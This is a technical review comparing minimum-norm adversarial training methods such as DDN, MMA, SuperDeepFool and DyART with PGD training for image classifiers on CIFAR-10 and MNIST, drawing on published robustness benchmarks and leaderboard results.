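Minimum-norm training probably doesn't beat PGD training on CIFAR-10 at the usual L2 perturbation size of 0.5. In early results, DDN training beat PGD training by more than 11 points, but the PGD network in that comparison was trained against L-infinity attacks. PGD networks trained against L2 attacks do about as well as the minimum-norm networks, or slightly better. Minimum-norm training may do better at larger perturbation sizes, and its advantage is clearer on MNIST.

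### The original claim

Rony and colleagues compared their DDN-trained networks with two that Mądry and colleagues published. They ran three minimum-norm attacks on each network: the full Carlini–Wagner attack, DeepFool with 100 steps, and DDN with 1,000 steps. For each image, they kept the smallest perturbation that any of the three found. The table shows robust accuracy under each attack and under all three together.

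| Network | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | DDN | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.5: clean training | 0.2% | 38.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.5: Mądry | 57.1% | 64.7% | 56.9% | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.5: DDN training | 67.9% | 69.9% | 68.0% | 67.6% |
| MNIST, ε = 1.5: clean training | 42.1% | 81.8% | 45.2% | 40.8% |
| MNIST, ε = 1.5: Mądry | 73.0% | 93.1% | 69.9% | 67.3% |
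| MNIST, ε = 1.5: DDN training | 88.0% | 92.7% | 87.6% | 87.2% |

The DDN-trained networks led by 11.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 19.9 points on MNIST. They also led at larger budgets, 39.9% to 24.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and 74.8% to 38.6% on MNIST at ε = 2.

The choice of attacks affected the comparison on MNIST. With DeepFool alone, the Mądry network would have looked slightly more robust than the DDN-trained one. Combining the attacks also lowered the Mądry network's accuracy by 2.6 points compared with DDN alone, but lowered the DDN-trained network's accuracy by only 0.4 points. The attacks evidently fooled the Mądry network on different images, so its true accuracy under attack may be lower still.

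Weak attacks therefore don't explain the lead. Rony and colleagues also used DDN training in the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where they finished third for robust models against attackers who had no access to the networks' internals. That result is hard to interpret because the entries differed in much more than the attack used in training.

### Why the comparison was uneven

Mądry and colleagues used L-infinity training for both their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Ding and colleagues, and also Croce and Hein, downloaded these public networks and listed them with the L-infinity models. The MNIST network's clean accuracy is 98.53% in all three papers, which suggests that all three report results for the same network. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

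An L2 attacker can use perturbations that this training did not cover. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5 must be spread over at least about 254 of the 3,072 pixel values to keep every change within 8/255. If the attacker concentrates it on fewer values, some changes exceed the training budget. On MNIST, where the L-infinity budget was 0.3, changing 25 pixels by 0.3 gives an L2 norm of 1.5. Changing six pixels by 0.6 gives a slightly smaller L2 norm, 1.47, but each change is twice as large as any in training.

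L-infinity training also trains the model against perturbations that the L2 test excludes. For example, changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm more than three times the L2 budget.

The comparison changed both the norm and the type of training attack, so it cannot show which produced the lead. Results from Ding and colleagues suggest that the norm produced most of it. They trained a much smaller Wide ResNet with L2 PGD at ε = 0.5, and it kept 65.6% accuracy at that budget, 9.5 points more than the Mądry network and only 0.9 points less than the DDN-trained network in the same test.

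The gap also shrinks on MNIST. At ε = 2, the DDN-trained network led the Mądry network by 36 points, but it led the best L2 PGD network in Ding and colleagues' tests by 5 points.

### AutoAttack on networks trained for L2

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.5 on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Two of the networks they tested were trained with PGD under L2. One is from the Robustness library from Mądry's lab, and the other is from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), who stop PGD training early to avoid overfitting.

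| Network | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Originally reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, Robustness library | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| PGD, Rice and others | PreActResNet-18 | 88.7% | 71.6% | 67.7% |
| DDN | WRN-28-10 | 89.1% | 67.6% | 66.4% |
| MMA | WRN-28-4 | 88.0% | 66.2% | 66.1% |

Both PGD networks score higher than the DDN and MMA networks. The Robustness library's network leads the DDN network by 2.8 points, about four standard errors, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain the gap. The Rice network leads the DDN network by 1.2 points, a little under two standard errors. The 0.3-point gap between DDN and MMA is too small to show a real difference.

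AutoAttack narrowed the gap between the methods. It lowered the Rice network's score by 3.9 points from the originally reported figure, but lowered the scores of the two minimum-norm networks, DDN and MMA, by only 1.2 and 0.1 points.

The architectures differ a lot in size. The DDN network has about 36 million weights, the ResNet-50 has 24 million, the PreActResNet-18 has 11 million and the MMA network has 6 million. Larger networks are usually more robust. In the L-infinity results that Croce and colleagues list, one training method reached 56.7% with a PreActResNet-18, 60.7% with a WRN-28-10 and 64.2% with an even larger Wide ResNet.

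If network size has a similar effect under L2, it would have helped the DDN network, which still ranked below two smaller PGD networks. It would have hurt the MMA network, so MMA's last place is weak evidence against the method.

The other training details matter too. The two networks trained with L2 PGD score 65.6% and 69.2%, although they use the same basic method. This 3.6-point difference is larger than the gap between the DDN network and either PGD network in the table. The AutoAttack results therefore refute the claim that DDN training has a large advantage, but they are weak evidence that PGD examples are better to train on.

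### MMA and PGD training on the same network

Ding and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison. They trained the same small Wide ResNet, WRN-28-4, with PGD at five L2 budgets and with MMA at three maximum margins, using the same learning-rate schedule and 50,000 updates for every network. They also downloaded and tested the larger DDN network.

The test ran 260 attacks per image on each network at every ε. Ten were 100-step PGD attacks on the network itself, half using cross-entropy and half using the difference between logits. The other 250 were transfer attacks from 25 other networks. For the DDN network and the MMA network that Croce and Hein also tested, the results at ε = 0.5 are within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's, so the test seems reliable at that ε.

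The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10. The MMA figures are averages of two training runs from different random starts.

| Training | Clean | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 0.5 | 89.1% | 65.6% | 33.2% | 11.3% | 2.3% |
| PGD, ε = 1 | 83.3% | 66.7% | 46.1% | 26.1% | 11.9% |
| PGD, ε = 1.5 | 75.8% | 62.7% | 48.3% | 33.7% | 20.1% |
| PGD, ε = 2.5 | 65.2% | 55.6% | 45.8% | 35.8% | 26.0% |
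| MMA, maximum margin 1 | 88.5% | 66.5% | 37.5% | 15.6% | 4.6% |
| MMA, maximum margin 2 | 84.7% | 65.6% | 45.1% | 26.9% | 13.4% |
| MMA, maximum margin 3 | 82.0% | 63.9% | 46.0% | 30.0% | 17.7% |
| DDN, cap of 1 | 89.1% | 66.5% | 39.0% | 16.6% | 5.0% |

At ε = 0.5, the best PGD network and the best MMA setting are 0.2 points apart, which is less than the 0.6 points between the two MMA runs with a maximum margin of 2. Those two runs differed by 1.6 points at ε = 2. Each PGD setting has only one run, so differences of about a point are weak evidence that either method is better.

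PGD at ε = 1 and MMA with a maximum margin of 2 perform similarly over the whole range. PGD is about a point better at the two smaller budgets, while MMA is 0.8 to 1.5 points better at the two larger budgets and 1.4 points better on clean images. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that PGD training with a well-chosen ε matches MMA here.

The case for minimum-norm training is stronger when clean accuracy has to stay high. MMA with a maximum margin of 1 has 0.6 points lower clean accuracy than PGD training at ε = 0.5, but 4.3 points higher accuracy at a test budget of 1. A PGD network trained at an ε between 0.5 and 1 might do better than either of the two in the table. Linear interpolation between those two gives about 35% accuracy at a test budget of 1 for a network with MMA's clean accuracy, while MMA reached 37.5%. This suggests a real advantage of perhaps 3 points for MMA, though the experiment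 did not include an intermediate PGD network.

The DDN network outperforms the network trained with PGD at ε = 0.5 by even more. It has the same clean accuracy and is 5.8 points more robust at a test budget of 1. But it has about six times as many weights, and its cap is twice as large as the PGD budget. The MMA result is better evidence because it compares networks of the same size.

MMA is also easier to tune. Tripling its maximum margin from 1 to 3 lowers clean accuracy by 6.5 points, while tripling the PGD budget from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers it by 13.3 points. MMA is therefore less risky for a developer who doesn't know how large the attacks will be.

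More surprisingly, PGD with the largest budget achieved the widest average margin, even though MMA is designed to increase it. Ding and colleagues measured the margin with the Carlini–Wagner attack on 1,000 images. The average perturbation was 1.19 for PGD at ε = 2.5 and 1.09 for MMA with a maximum margin of 3.

As on the training images, the PGD network's margins were very uneven. More than a third were zero because it misclassified the clean images, while the top quarter were above 2.10, compared with 1.73 for the MMA network. Most users would prefer the MMA network despite its smaller average margin, because it classified 81% of these clean images correctly and the PGD network only 65%.

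### A clearer advantage on MNIST

On MNIST, Ding and colleagues used the same small convolutional network, LeNet5, for PGD and MMA. For DDN, they again used a larger, downloaded network.

| Training | Clean | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 1 | 99.3% | 95.1% | 46.8% | 2.7% |
| PGD, ε = 2 | 98.8% | 94.8% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| PGD, ε = 3 | 97.1% | 90.0% | 71.0% | 38.9% |
| PGD, ε = 4 | 93.4% | 82.3% | 66.3% | 43.4% |
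| MMA, maximum margin 4 | 98.8% | 94.0% | 73.9% | 38.6% |
| DDN, cap of 2.4 | 99.0% | 95.7% | 77.7% | 25.4% |

An MMA-trained network is as robust as one trained with PGD at ε = 3 against the largest attacks in the table and beats it everywhere else, by 4 points against attacks at ε = 1. It has the same clean accuracy as a network trained with PGD at ε = 2 and is 24 points more robust to attacks at ε = 3.

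PGD training still does better against very large perturbations. Training with PGD at ε = 4 gives the highest accuracy at a test budget of 3, but lowers accuracy on clean images by more than 5 points. The DDN network beats PGD training at ε = 2 in every column, though the DDN network's size may have helped.

This comparison is the best evidence for minimum-norm training under L2, because MMA and PGD shared a network and a training schedule. But MNIST is an easy dataset, and the advantage was much larger on it than on CIFAR-10. Ding and colleagues note that the methods behave very differently on the two datasets and leave the reason to future work.

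### SuperDeepFool training against DDN training

SuperDeepFool usually finds smaller perturbations than DDN, so training on its examples might produce wider margins. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared their SuperDeepFool-trained network with Rony and colleagues' DDN-trained network, both WRN-28-10 networks for CIFAR-10. The table shows robust accuracy under L2 AutoAttack on 1,000 test images.

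| ε | DDN training | SuperDeepFool training | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 89.1% | 90.8% | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 78.1% | 83.1% | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 73.0% | 79.7% | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 67.5% | 68.1% | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 61.7% | 63.9% | 2.2 |

SuperDeepFool training is ahead at every budget, but its leads at 0.5 (six images in 1,000) and 0.6 are well within sampling error.

The SuperDeepFool-trained network's larger leads at 0.3 and 0.4 are not convincing because its curve is uneven. It loses 11.6 points between 0.4 and 0.5, but only 3.4 in the step before and 4.2 in the step after. The DDN-trained network loses between 5.1 and 5.8 points in each step.

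If the figures are right, 116 of the 1,000 images have margins between 0.4 and 0.5, but only 34 have margins between 0.3 and 0.4, and 42 between 0.5 and 0.6. Chance is very unlikely to produce such an uneven distribution. A property of the network could in principle explain it, but an error in one or more of the test runs seems more likely. If the first two scores are too high, SuperDeepFool training has little advantage over this range. If the last two are too low, its advantage at 0.5 is much larger than 0.6 points. Finding out would require repeating the test.

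The difference between the networks is larger under minimum-norm attacks. Under the SuperDeepFool attack, the median perturbation was 1.01 for the network trained with SuperDeepFool, 38% higher than the 0.73 for the network trained with DDN. The DDN, FAB and ALMA attacks gave similar medians, from 1.02 to 1.06 for the SuperDeepFool-trained network and from 0.71 to 0.75 for the DDN-trained network.

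FMN was the exception, with a median of 1.43 for both networks. It probably failed to get close to the boundary, since the other attacks found much smaller perturbations. This row may also contain an error, because another table in the same paper gives FMN's median on the DDN-trained network as 1.10.

The 38% increase may be too high because the DDN-trained network's median looks low. Using the DDN attack, Rony and colleagues measured a median of 0.82 on this network, while Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report 0.73. The AutoAttack results fit the higher figure better. Accuracy was 61.7% at ε = 0.6 and was falling by nearly 6 points per 0.1, which would bring it to 50% at about 0.8. Compared with 0.82, a median of 1.01 is a 23% increase. The two papers report nearly the same mean under the DDN attack, 0.87 and 0.86. SuperDeepFool training raised this mean by 27%, to 1.09.

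### What else could explain the wider margins?

SuperDeepFool training also had a higher cap than DDN training (2.6 against 1) and more adversarial epochs. A larger training budget can widen the average margin without changing accuracy much at ε = 0.5. When Ding and colleagues raised the PGD budget from 0.5 to 1, the average Carlini–Wagner perturbation grew 26%, from 0.80 to 1.01, but accuracy at a test budget of 0.5 rose by only 1.1 points. The change from DDN to SuperDeepFool training looks similar, with a 27% wider average margin and a 0.6-point gain in accuracy.

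However, the cap can't easily explain the clean accuracy. The larger PGD budget lowered clean accuracy by almost 6 points, whereas the SuperDeepFool network's was 1.7 points higher than the DDN network's. Either SuperDeepFool examples harm clean accuracy less, or something else in the training recipe helped.

If the reported margins are accurate, this network is exceptionally robust. A median margin of 1.01 means it should keep about 50% accuracy at ε = 1. In the L2 experiments by Ding and colleagues, no network reached 49% at that budget, and the PGD network that came closest in the table had a clean accuracy of just 75.8%. The SuperDeepFool network is much larger, which could explain part of the difference. Running AutoAttack at ε = 1 would be a useful check on the margins, but the published L2 tests stop at 0.6.

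The results support the SuperDeepFool recipe as a whole more than they support the attack itself, because no test gives both attacks the same cap and number of epochs.

### The missing PGD network

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues did not compare against a PGD-trained network. They chose the DDN-trained network as the baseline because it had been more robust than a PGD-trained one in earlier work. That result came from the comparison with the L-infinity networks, so it doesn't show that beating DDN training also means beating PGD training under L2.

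They conclude only that ordinary adversarial training with minimum-norm attacks such as SuperDeepFool "can potentially outperform PGD-based models". Their results leave that possibility open but do not test it.

The DDN-trained network scored about 1 point higher on the 1,000 images than on the full test set. If the same applies to the SuperDeepFool network, its 68.1% corresponds to about 67% on the full set. The Robustness library's PGD network scored 69.2%, with the same clean accuracy of 90.8% and fewer weights. By this rough comparison, the SuperDeepFool network probably does not beat the better of the two PGD networks at ε = 0.5, unless its score at that budget is one of the faulty ones.

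All these networks are far from the best L2 results. In the AutoAttack tests by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, a 2021 network by Rebuffi and others kept 82.3% accuracy at ε = 0.5, about 14 points more than the SuperDeepFool network, and had 95.7% accuracy on clean images. Another network by Rebuffi and others also had wider margins, with a median of 1.19 under the SuperDeepFool attack.

Network size and training data can produce differences this large. Under L-infinity, Croce and colleagues list two networks from one paper that share an architecture. The one trained with extra data has a robust accuracy of 65.9%, and the other has 57.1%. The choice between PGD and minimum-norm examples seems to matter much less under L2. At ε = 0.5, the two PGD networks and two minimum-norm networks in the AutoAttack table are within about 3 points of each other.

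## Does minimum-norm training beat PGD training under L-infinity?

Whether minimum-norm training beats PGD training under L-infinity depends on the method. MMA looked slightly better than PGD training in its developers' tests, but PGD training did better under AutoAttack. DyART, which also trains on boundary points, beats PGD training by about 1.5 points on CIFAR-10. That lead is small compared with the effects of early stopping, extra training images and larger networks.

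### MMA's own tests

Ding and colleagues trained the same small network, WRN-28-4, with PGD at eight L-infinity budgets from 4/255 to 32/255, and with MMA at three maximum margins. They tested every network at the same eight budgets, running 320 attacks per image at each budget with the same mix of direct and transfer attacks as under L2.

The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10, with budgets in units of 1/255. The MMA figures are averages of two training runs. The last two columns are averages of clean and robust accuracy, the first over test budgets up to 8/255 and the second over all eight test budgets.

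| Training | Clean | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | Average to 8 | Average to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 8 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 26.6% | 12.3% | 66.4% | 27.3% |
| PGD, ε = 12 | 77.9% | 63.9% | 48.2% | 32.1% | 18.7% | 63.3% | 28.5% |
| PGD, ε = 16 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 33.6% | 22.7% | 57.6% | 28.3% |
| MMA, maximum margin 12 | 88.8% | 67.5% | 43.2% | 23.3% | 10.6% | 66.5% | 26.5% |
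| MMA, maximum margin 20 | 86.2% | 66.2% | 46.5% | 29.9% | 16.9% | 66.3% | 28.8% |
| MMA, maximum margin 32 | 84.6% | 64.6% | 46.6% | 30.9% | 18.6% | 65.2% | 29.2% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, PGD training with ε = 8/255 and the two larger MMA settings are about equally robust. The gaps among them are smaller than the 1.2-point difference between the two runs with a maximum margin of 32/255. MMA does better at larger budgets. With a maximum margin of 20/255, it has about 1 point higher clean accuracy than PGD training at 8/255 and is 4.6 points more robust at 16/255.

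Ding and colleagues summarise each network by the average in the last column, where MMA scores highest. This measure suits a method that fixes no ε. A PGD-trained network loses robustness quickly beyond its training budget, and raising that budget lowers clean accuracy, so every choice of ε does badly somewhere in the range. Six of the nine numbers in the average come from attack budgets above 8/255, and they account for all of MMA's 2-point lead over PGD training at 8/255. If the average stops at 8/255, PGD training is 1.2 points ahead of the same MMA setting and level with the other two MMA settings.

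Both averages are valid. The one covering more perturbation sizes is reasonable if attackers might use large perturbations, but it includes 32/255, which Ding and colleagues themselves call "impossible-to-be-robust". If the attack size is known and clean accuracy matters little, PGD training at a larger ε is the better choice, since at least one PGD-trained network beat every MMA network at each test perturbation size from 8/255 to 16/255.

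Ding and colleagues also downloaded a TRADES network, which averaged 30.5%, higher than any MMA network. Compared with the better MMA run at the largest maximum margin, it was ahead up to 12/255 and slightly behind from 16/255 to 20/255. But it is a WRN-34-10, which has several times as many weights as the MMA networks.

### MNIST: a gradual start works as well

On MNIST, plain PGD training failed at the largest training budget, ε = 0.45, where the network's accuracy was 11.4% on clean images and at every attack size. MMA with the same maximum margin reached 98.9% on clean images and 85.0% at an attack size of 0.4.

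However, PGD training with ε = 0.45 also works if ε starts at zero and grows over the first epochs. That version had the same clean accuracy as MMA and 87.3% robust accuracy at 0.4. Ding and colleagues conclude that MMA has no benefit beyond that of gradually increasing ε here, and suspect that MNIST is too easy for a separate perturbation size for each example to matter. But under L2, MMA had a clear advantage on MNIST.

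### AutoAttack reverses the result

When Croce and Hein tested the better of the two MMA networks with a maximum margin of 32/255, its robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 47.2% to 41.4%. The table compares this network with two networks that appear in both papers.

| Network | Test by Ding and colleagues | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 47.2% | 50.1% | 41.7% | 41.4% |
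| PGD, Mądry | 44.7% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 52.9% | 55.3% | 53.1% | 53.1% |

The original test overestimated MMA's score by 5.7 points and the PGD-trained network's by 0.6, so comparing MMA with PGD training on that test favours MMA. Croce and Hein did not test the WRN-28-4 that Ding and colleagues trained with PGD at 8/255. If its score also fell by 0.6 points, it would be about 45.8%, more than 4 points above MMA's. Croce and Hein tested TRADES at 0.031, slightly below 8/255, which may explain why its score did not fall.

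Targeted attacks exposed MMA's weakness. APGD with the untargeted DLR loss left the MMA network at 50.3% accuracy, while the targeted form, which tries each wrong class in turn, brought it down to 41.7%. Targeting made a difference of only 1.8 points on the Mądry network. Apparently, an untargeted attack on the MMA network often moves toward a wrong class that isn't the one with the nearest boundary.

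This may also indicate a flaw in the training. MMA finds its boundary points with an untargeted attack, so it could have missed the same nearby boundaries and never pushed them away. Under L2, targeting lowered the MMA network's score by 0.4 points, which is consistent with the original L2 results holding up under AutoAttack.

### The leaderboard at 8/255

The next table compares MMA with PGD training and with the other methods that use the distance to the boundary. The figures are AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10 from the April 2026 version of the RobustBench leaderboard.

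| Training | Architecture | Extra images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | WRN-28-4 | none | 84.4% | 41.4% |
| PGD, Mądry | WRN-34-10 | none | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| PGD, Robustness library | ResNet-50 | none | 87.0% | 49.3% |
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | none | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| PGD, Rice | WRN-34-20 | none | 85.3% | 53.4% |
| Friendly | WRN-34-10 | none | 84.5% | 53.5% |
| GAIRAT | WRN-28-10 | real | 89.4% | 59.6% |
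| HAT | WRN-34-10 | real | 91.5% | 62.8% |
| DyART | WRN-28-10 | 10 million synthetic | 93.7% | 63.9% |

MMA has the lowest score and also by far the smallest network, with about 6 million weights. Three other methods appear on the leaderboard with both a ResNet-18 and a WRN-34-10, and the larger network scores 4.7 to 7.0 points higher. Adding 7 points to MMA's score to allow for its size would still leave it about 5 points below TRADES, friendly training and the Rice network. Fast adversarial training also beats MMA with a fairly small network, scoring 43.2% and 43.9% in two PreActResNet-18 entries.

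MMA was still 9 points behind PGD training in Xu and colleagues' AutoAttack tests, which used a larger Wide ResNet.

The three PGD-trained networks differ by more than 9 points, although they use the same kind of attack. Early stopping probably accounts for much of this. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used TRADES to train a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs on the original CIFAR-10 images. Its AutoAttack score was 54.6% at epoch 86, its best, and 44.9% at the last epoch. The first score is close to that of the Rice network, whose developers stopped early, and the second is close to that of the Mądry network. In the GAIRAT paper's rerun of PGD training, early stopping helped less, adding about 5 points under a strong PGD attack, so its contribution to the Rice score is uncertain. The Rice network is also twice as wide as the Mądry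 network.

Ding and colleagues kept the version of each network with the widest average margin on held-out images, so training for too long can't explain MMA's low score, at least not in the same way.

Friendly training's 53.5% matches the Rice network's score. This entry may combine the method with TRADES. It is probably not the plain version, since its clean accuracy is almost 5 points below the 89.3% in the original experiment.

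### DyART and HAT against similar networks

All the scores above 59% come from training with extra images, so we can't tell from the table whether the methods themselves helped. GAIRAT, for example, barely improved on the method it modified. For DyART and HAT, the leaderboard and the experiments by Wang and colleagues allow a closer comparison. Every network in this table is a WRN-28-10, and every method except DyART and HAT uses a fixed budget.

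| Training | Synthetic images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 1 million | 88.2% | 61.0% |
| Rebuffi and others | 1 million | 87.3% | 60.7% |
| Wang, 400 epochs | 1 million | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| DyART | 10 million | 93.7% | 63.9% |
| Wang, 400 epochs | 10 million | 91.3% | 64.2% |
| Wang, 2,400 epochs | 20 million | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| Gowal and others | 100 million | 87.5% | 63.4% |

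DyART is 3.4 points less robust than the best of the Wang networks, but that network was trained on twice as many images and for a very long time. When both methods use 10 million images and 400 epochs, they are within 0.3 points of each other in robustness, and DyART has 2.4 points higher clean accuracy. DyART also slightly outscores the network by Gowal and others, which used ten times as many images.

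The comparison is still imperfect because the quality of the synthetic images affects robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues generated a million images with the same diffusion model at different numbers of sampling steps. Training on the lowest-quality images gave a robust accuracy of 57.8%, and training on the best gave 63.4%. They also used a newer image generator than Rebuffi, Gowal and their colleagues, which probably explains much of their lead at 1 million images. The leaderboard doesn't list DyART's generator or its number of epochs.

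On a PreActResNet-18 with a million synthetic images, HAT is 0.4 points more robust than the Rebuffi method and has 3.3 points higher clean accuracy. The higher clean accuracy is consistent with HAT's aim of limiting excessive margins, but the difference in robustness is too small to show a gain.

The best evidence that boundary training improves robustness is DyART's lead of about 1.5 points over PGD training in the experiment Xu and colleagues ran without extra training images. That lead is about twice the sampling error for two independent tests of 10,000 images, and it comes from the paper that introduced DyART.

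### What produced the leading scores

The highest known robust accuracy on the leaderboard is 73.7%, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks the MeanSparse network first, but it uses only AutoAttack, and an adapted attack drops MeanSparse to second place. Bunzel counts 98 robust networks in this category, the newest from 2024.

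The attack used in training has hardly changed since 2017. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same budget and step size as Mądry and colleagues, with ten PGD steps instead of seven, together with the TRADES loss. They took this recipe from Wang and colleagues, so the two papers show how far robustness can rise while the training attack stays the same:

| Network and training | AutoAttack | Gain in points |
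|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, original images only, last of 400 epochs | 44.9% | |
| Same, at the best epoch | 54.6% | 9.7 |
| With 20 million synthetic images, 400 epochs | 63.7% | 9.1 |
| Same, 2,400 epochs | 67.3% | 3.6 |
| WRN-70-16, 50 million synthetic images, 2,000 epochs | 70.7% | 3.4 |
| WRN-94-16, 300 million synthetic images | 73.7% | 3.0 |

The gains add up to almost 29 points, compared with DyART's 1.5, though the size of each gain depends on the order in which they are added. Early stopping and extra data both reduce overfitting, but extra data reduces it more. With 20 million synthetic images, the best and last epochs differ by less than 0.3 points, so early stopping no longer helps.

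Longer training also helps only when there are enough images. Doubling the schedule to 800 epochs lowered the best score from 54.6% to 53.1% without synthetic images, but raised it from 63.7% to 65.7% with 20 million. Adding images alone eventually helps little. At 400 epochs, going from 1 million to 50 million added only 1.2 points. Network size has its clearest separate effect at 1 million images and 400 epochs, where replacing the WRN-28-10 with a WRN-70-16 added 2.2 points.

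Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a scaling law to such effects. For synthetic images of perfect quality, one version is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $L$ is the loss, a mix of clean and adversarial loss, $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but $E$ remains. They found that $N$ and $D$ should grow at about the same rate when the images are good. A network with 79 million weights, sized according to their laws, beat the earlier 267-million-weight leader by about 1 point with the same training computation.

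The remaining loss $E$ corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. To see why it might not be higher, three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. They judged 727 of these to be invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like another class. Three colleagues are a small and not very independent panel, but any fixed perturbation budget does have this problem. Bartoldson and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that the attacks used in training produce invalid images. In principle, this supports varying the perturbation size by image, because the correct label stops applying at a different distance for each one.

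Even so, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance by scaling alone would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, a billion times the roughly $10^{21}$ used for their leading network. They call for more efficient training algorithms and better architectures instead.

### Why few have tried minimum-norm training under L-infinity

The evidence on minimum-norm training under L-infinity comes mostly from MMA and DyART. DDN is an L2 attack, and the network that Rony and colleagues trained with it has no L-infinity counterpart. SuperDeepFool has an L-infinity version, but Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested it only by attacking two existing networks, so we don't know whether training on its examples would beat PGD training.

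The method is also harder to apply under L-infinity. The theorem behind MMA assumes that the nearest boundary point is unique, and this assumption fails more easily under that norm. Suppose a linear classifier has weights (3, 0) and a score of 6. Under L2, the only smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary is (−2, 0). Under L-infinity, (−2, 1) and (−2, −2) are equally small, because the second input can change by up to 2 without increasing the norm. Neural networks rarely have gradients of exactly zero, but small gradients can leave many perturbations nearly tied for smallest.

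Computation is another obstacle, because a 100-step attack like DDN takes about nine times as many passes per update as 10-step PGD. That would be hard to justify on hundreds of millions of images. DyART's updates take only about 2.2 times as long as PGD's. When training images are scarce, the extra time seems worthwhile, since longer fixed-budget training doesn't help. With 20 million synthetic images, doubling the length of fixed-budget training adds 2 points, so DyART would have to gain at least that much to justify its extra time.

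The leaderboard also gives developers little reason to switch. It ranks networks by their robustness at 8/255, a budget that PGD training can target directly, and doesn't count robustness at larger budgets, where MMA did best in its own tests. Recent work still uses the standard attack. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses TRADES with ten PGD steps at 8/255 and tries to improve how the classifier learns from a diffusion model.

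## What does robustness cost in clean accuracy, and does it carry over between norms?

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a normally trained Wide ResNet at 94.8% and the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues at 87.1%. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because the features that best predict a label do not always stay predictive under attack.

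### Why robustness can lower clean accuracy

Tsipras and others built a simple model of this conflict, which Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, also use. Each input belongs to class $y = +1$ or $y = -1$ with equal probability. It has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim N(y\eta,\, 1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

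Each weak feature is almost pure noise and leans only slightly towards the right class, but thousands of them together are very informative. With $p = 0.9$, $\alpha = 2$ and $d = 3{,}072$, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, η is 0.036. The strong feature alone predicts the class correctly 90% of the time, the weak features together 97.7%, and the best combination of all the features 98.8%.

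Suppose an L-infinity attacker can change every feature by 2η, or 0.072. This barely affects the strong feature, but it makes all the weak features lean towards the wrong class. The accuracy of the best combination falls from 98.8% to 6.7%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays at 90%.

Every other classifier has the same tradeoff. An attacked input from the positive class whose strong feature is right has a positive strong feature and weak features that lean negative. A clean input from the negative class whose strong feature is wrong looks the same, so a classifier that gets one right gets the other wrong. These attacked inputs are nine times as common as the matching clean ones (90% against 10%), so each percentage point of clean error allows at most nine points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 90% robust accuracy must therefore have a clean error of at least 10%.

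### How much of the loss is avoidable?

The clean accuracy lost to robustness in this model depends heavily on ε. If the attacker can change each feature by only η/4, or 0.009, the best combination keeps 96.5% accuracy under attack, and there is little reason to give up the weak features.

A badly chosen ε also causes problems in practice. In the L2 experiments by Ding and colleagues, doubling the PGD training budget from 0.5 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by almost 6 points and raised robustness at 0.5 by about 1 point. The larger budget would be a poor choice for a developer who cares only about perturbations up to 0.5.

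Limited training data accounts for another part of the loss in clean accuracy. In RobustBench's listings for the WRN-70-16 from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, extra images raised clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1% and robust accuracy by almost 9 points. Both could improve because the network trained without those images had not reached the best possible trade-off between them.

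The most robust network on the leaderboard has 93.7% clean accuracy, only 1.1 points below the normally trained Wide ResNet. Under L2, the adversarially trained network by Rebuffi and others has 95.7% clean accuracy, compared with 94.7% for the normally trained network that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested. These comparisons favor adversarial training, since normal training would also benefit from larger networks and more images. Even so, much of the clean-accuracy gap in the early results seems to come from the training set and the recipe.

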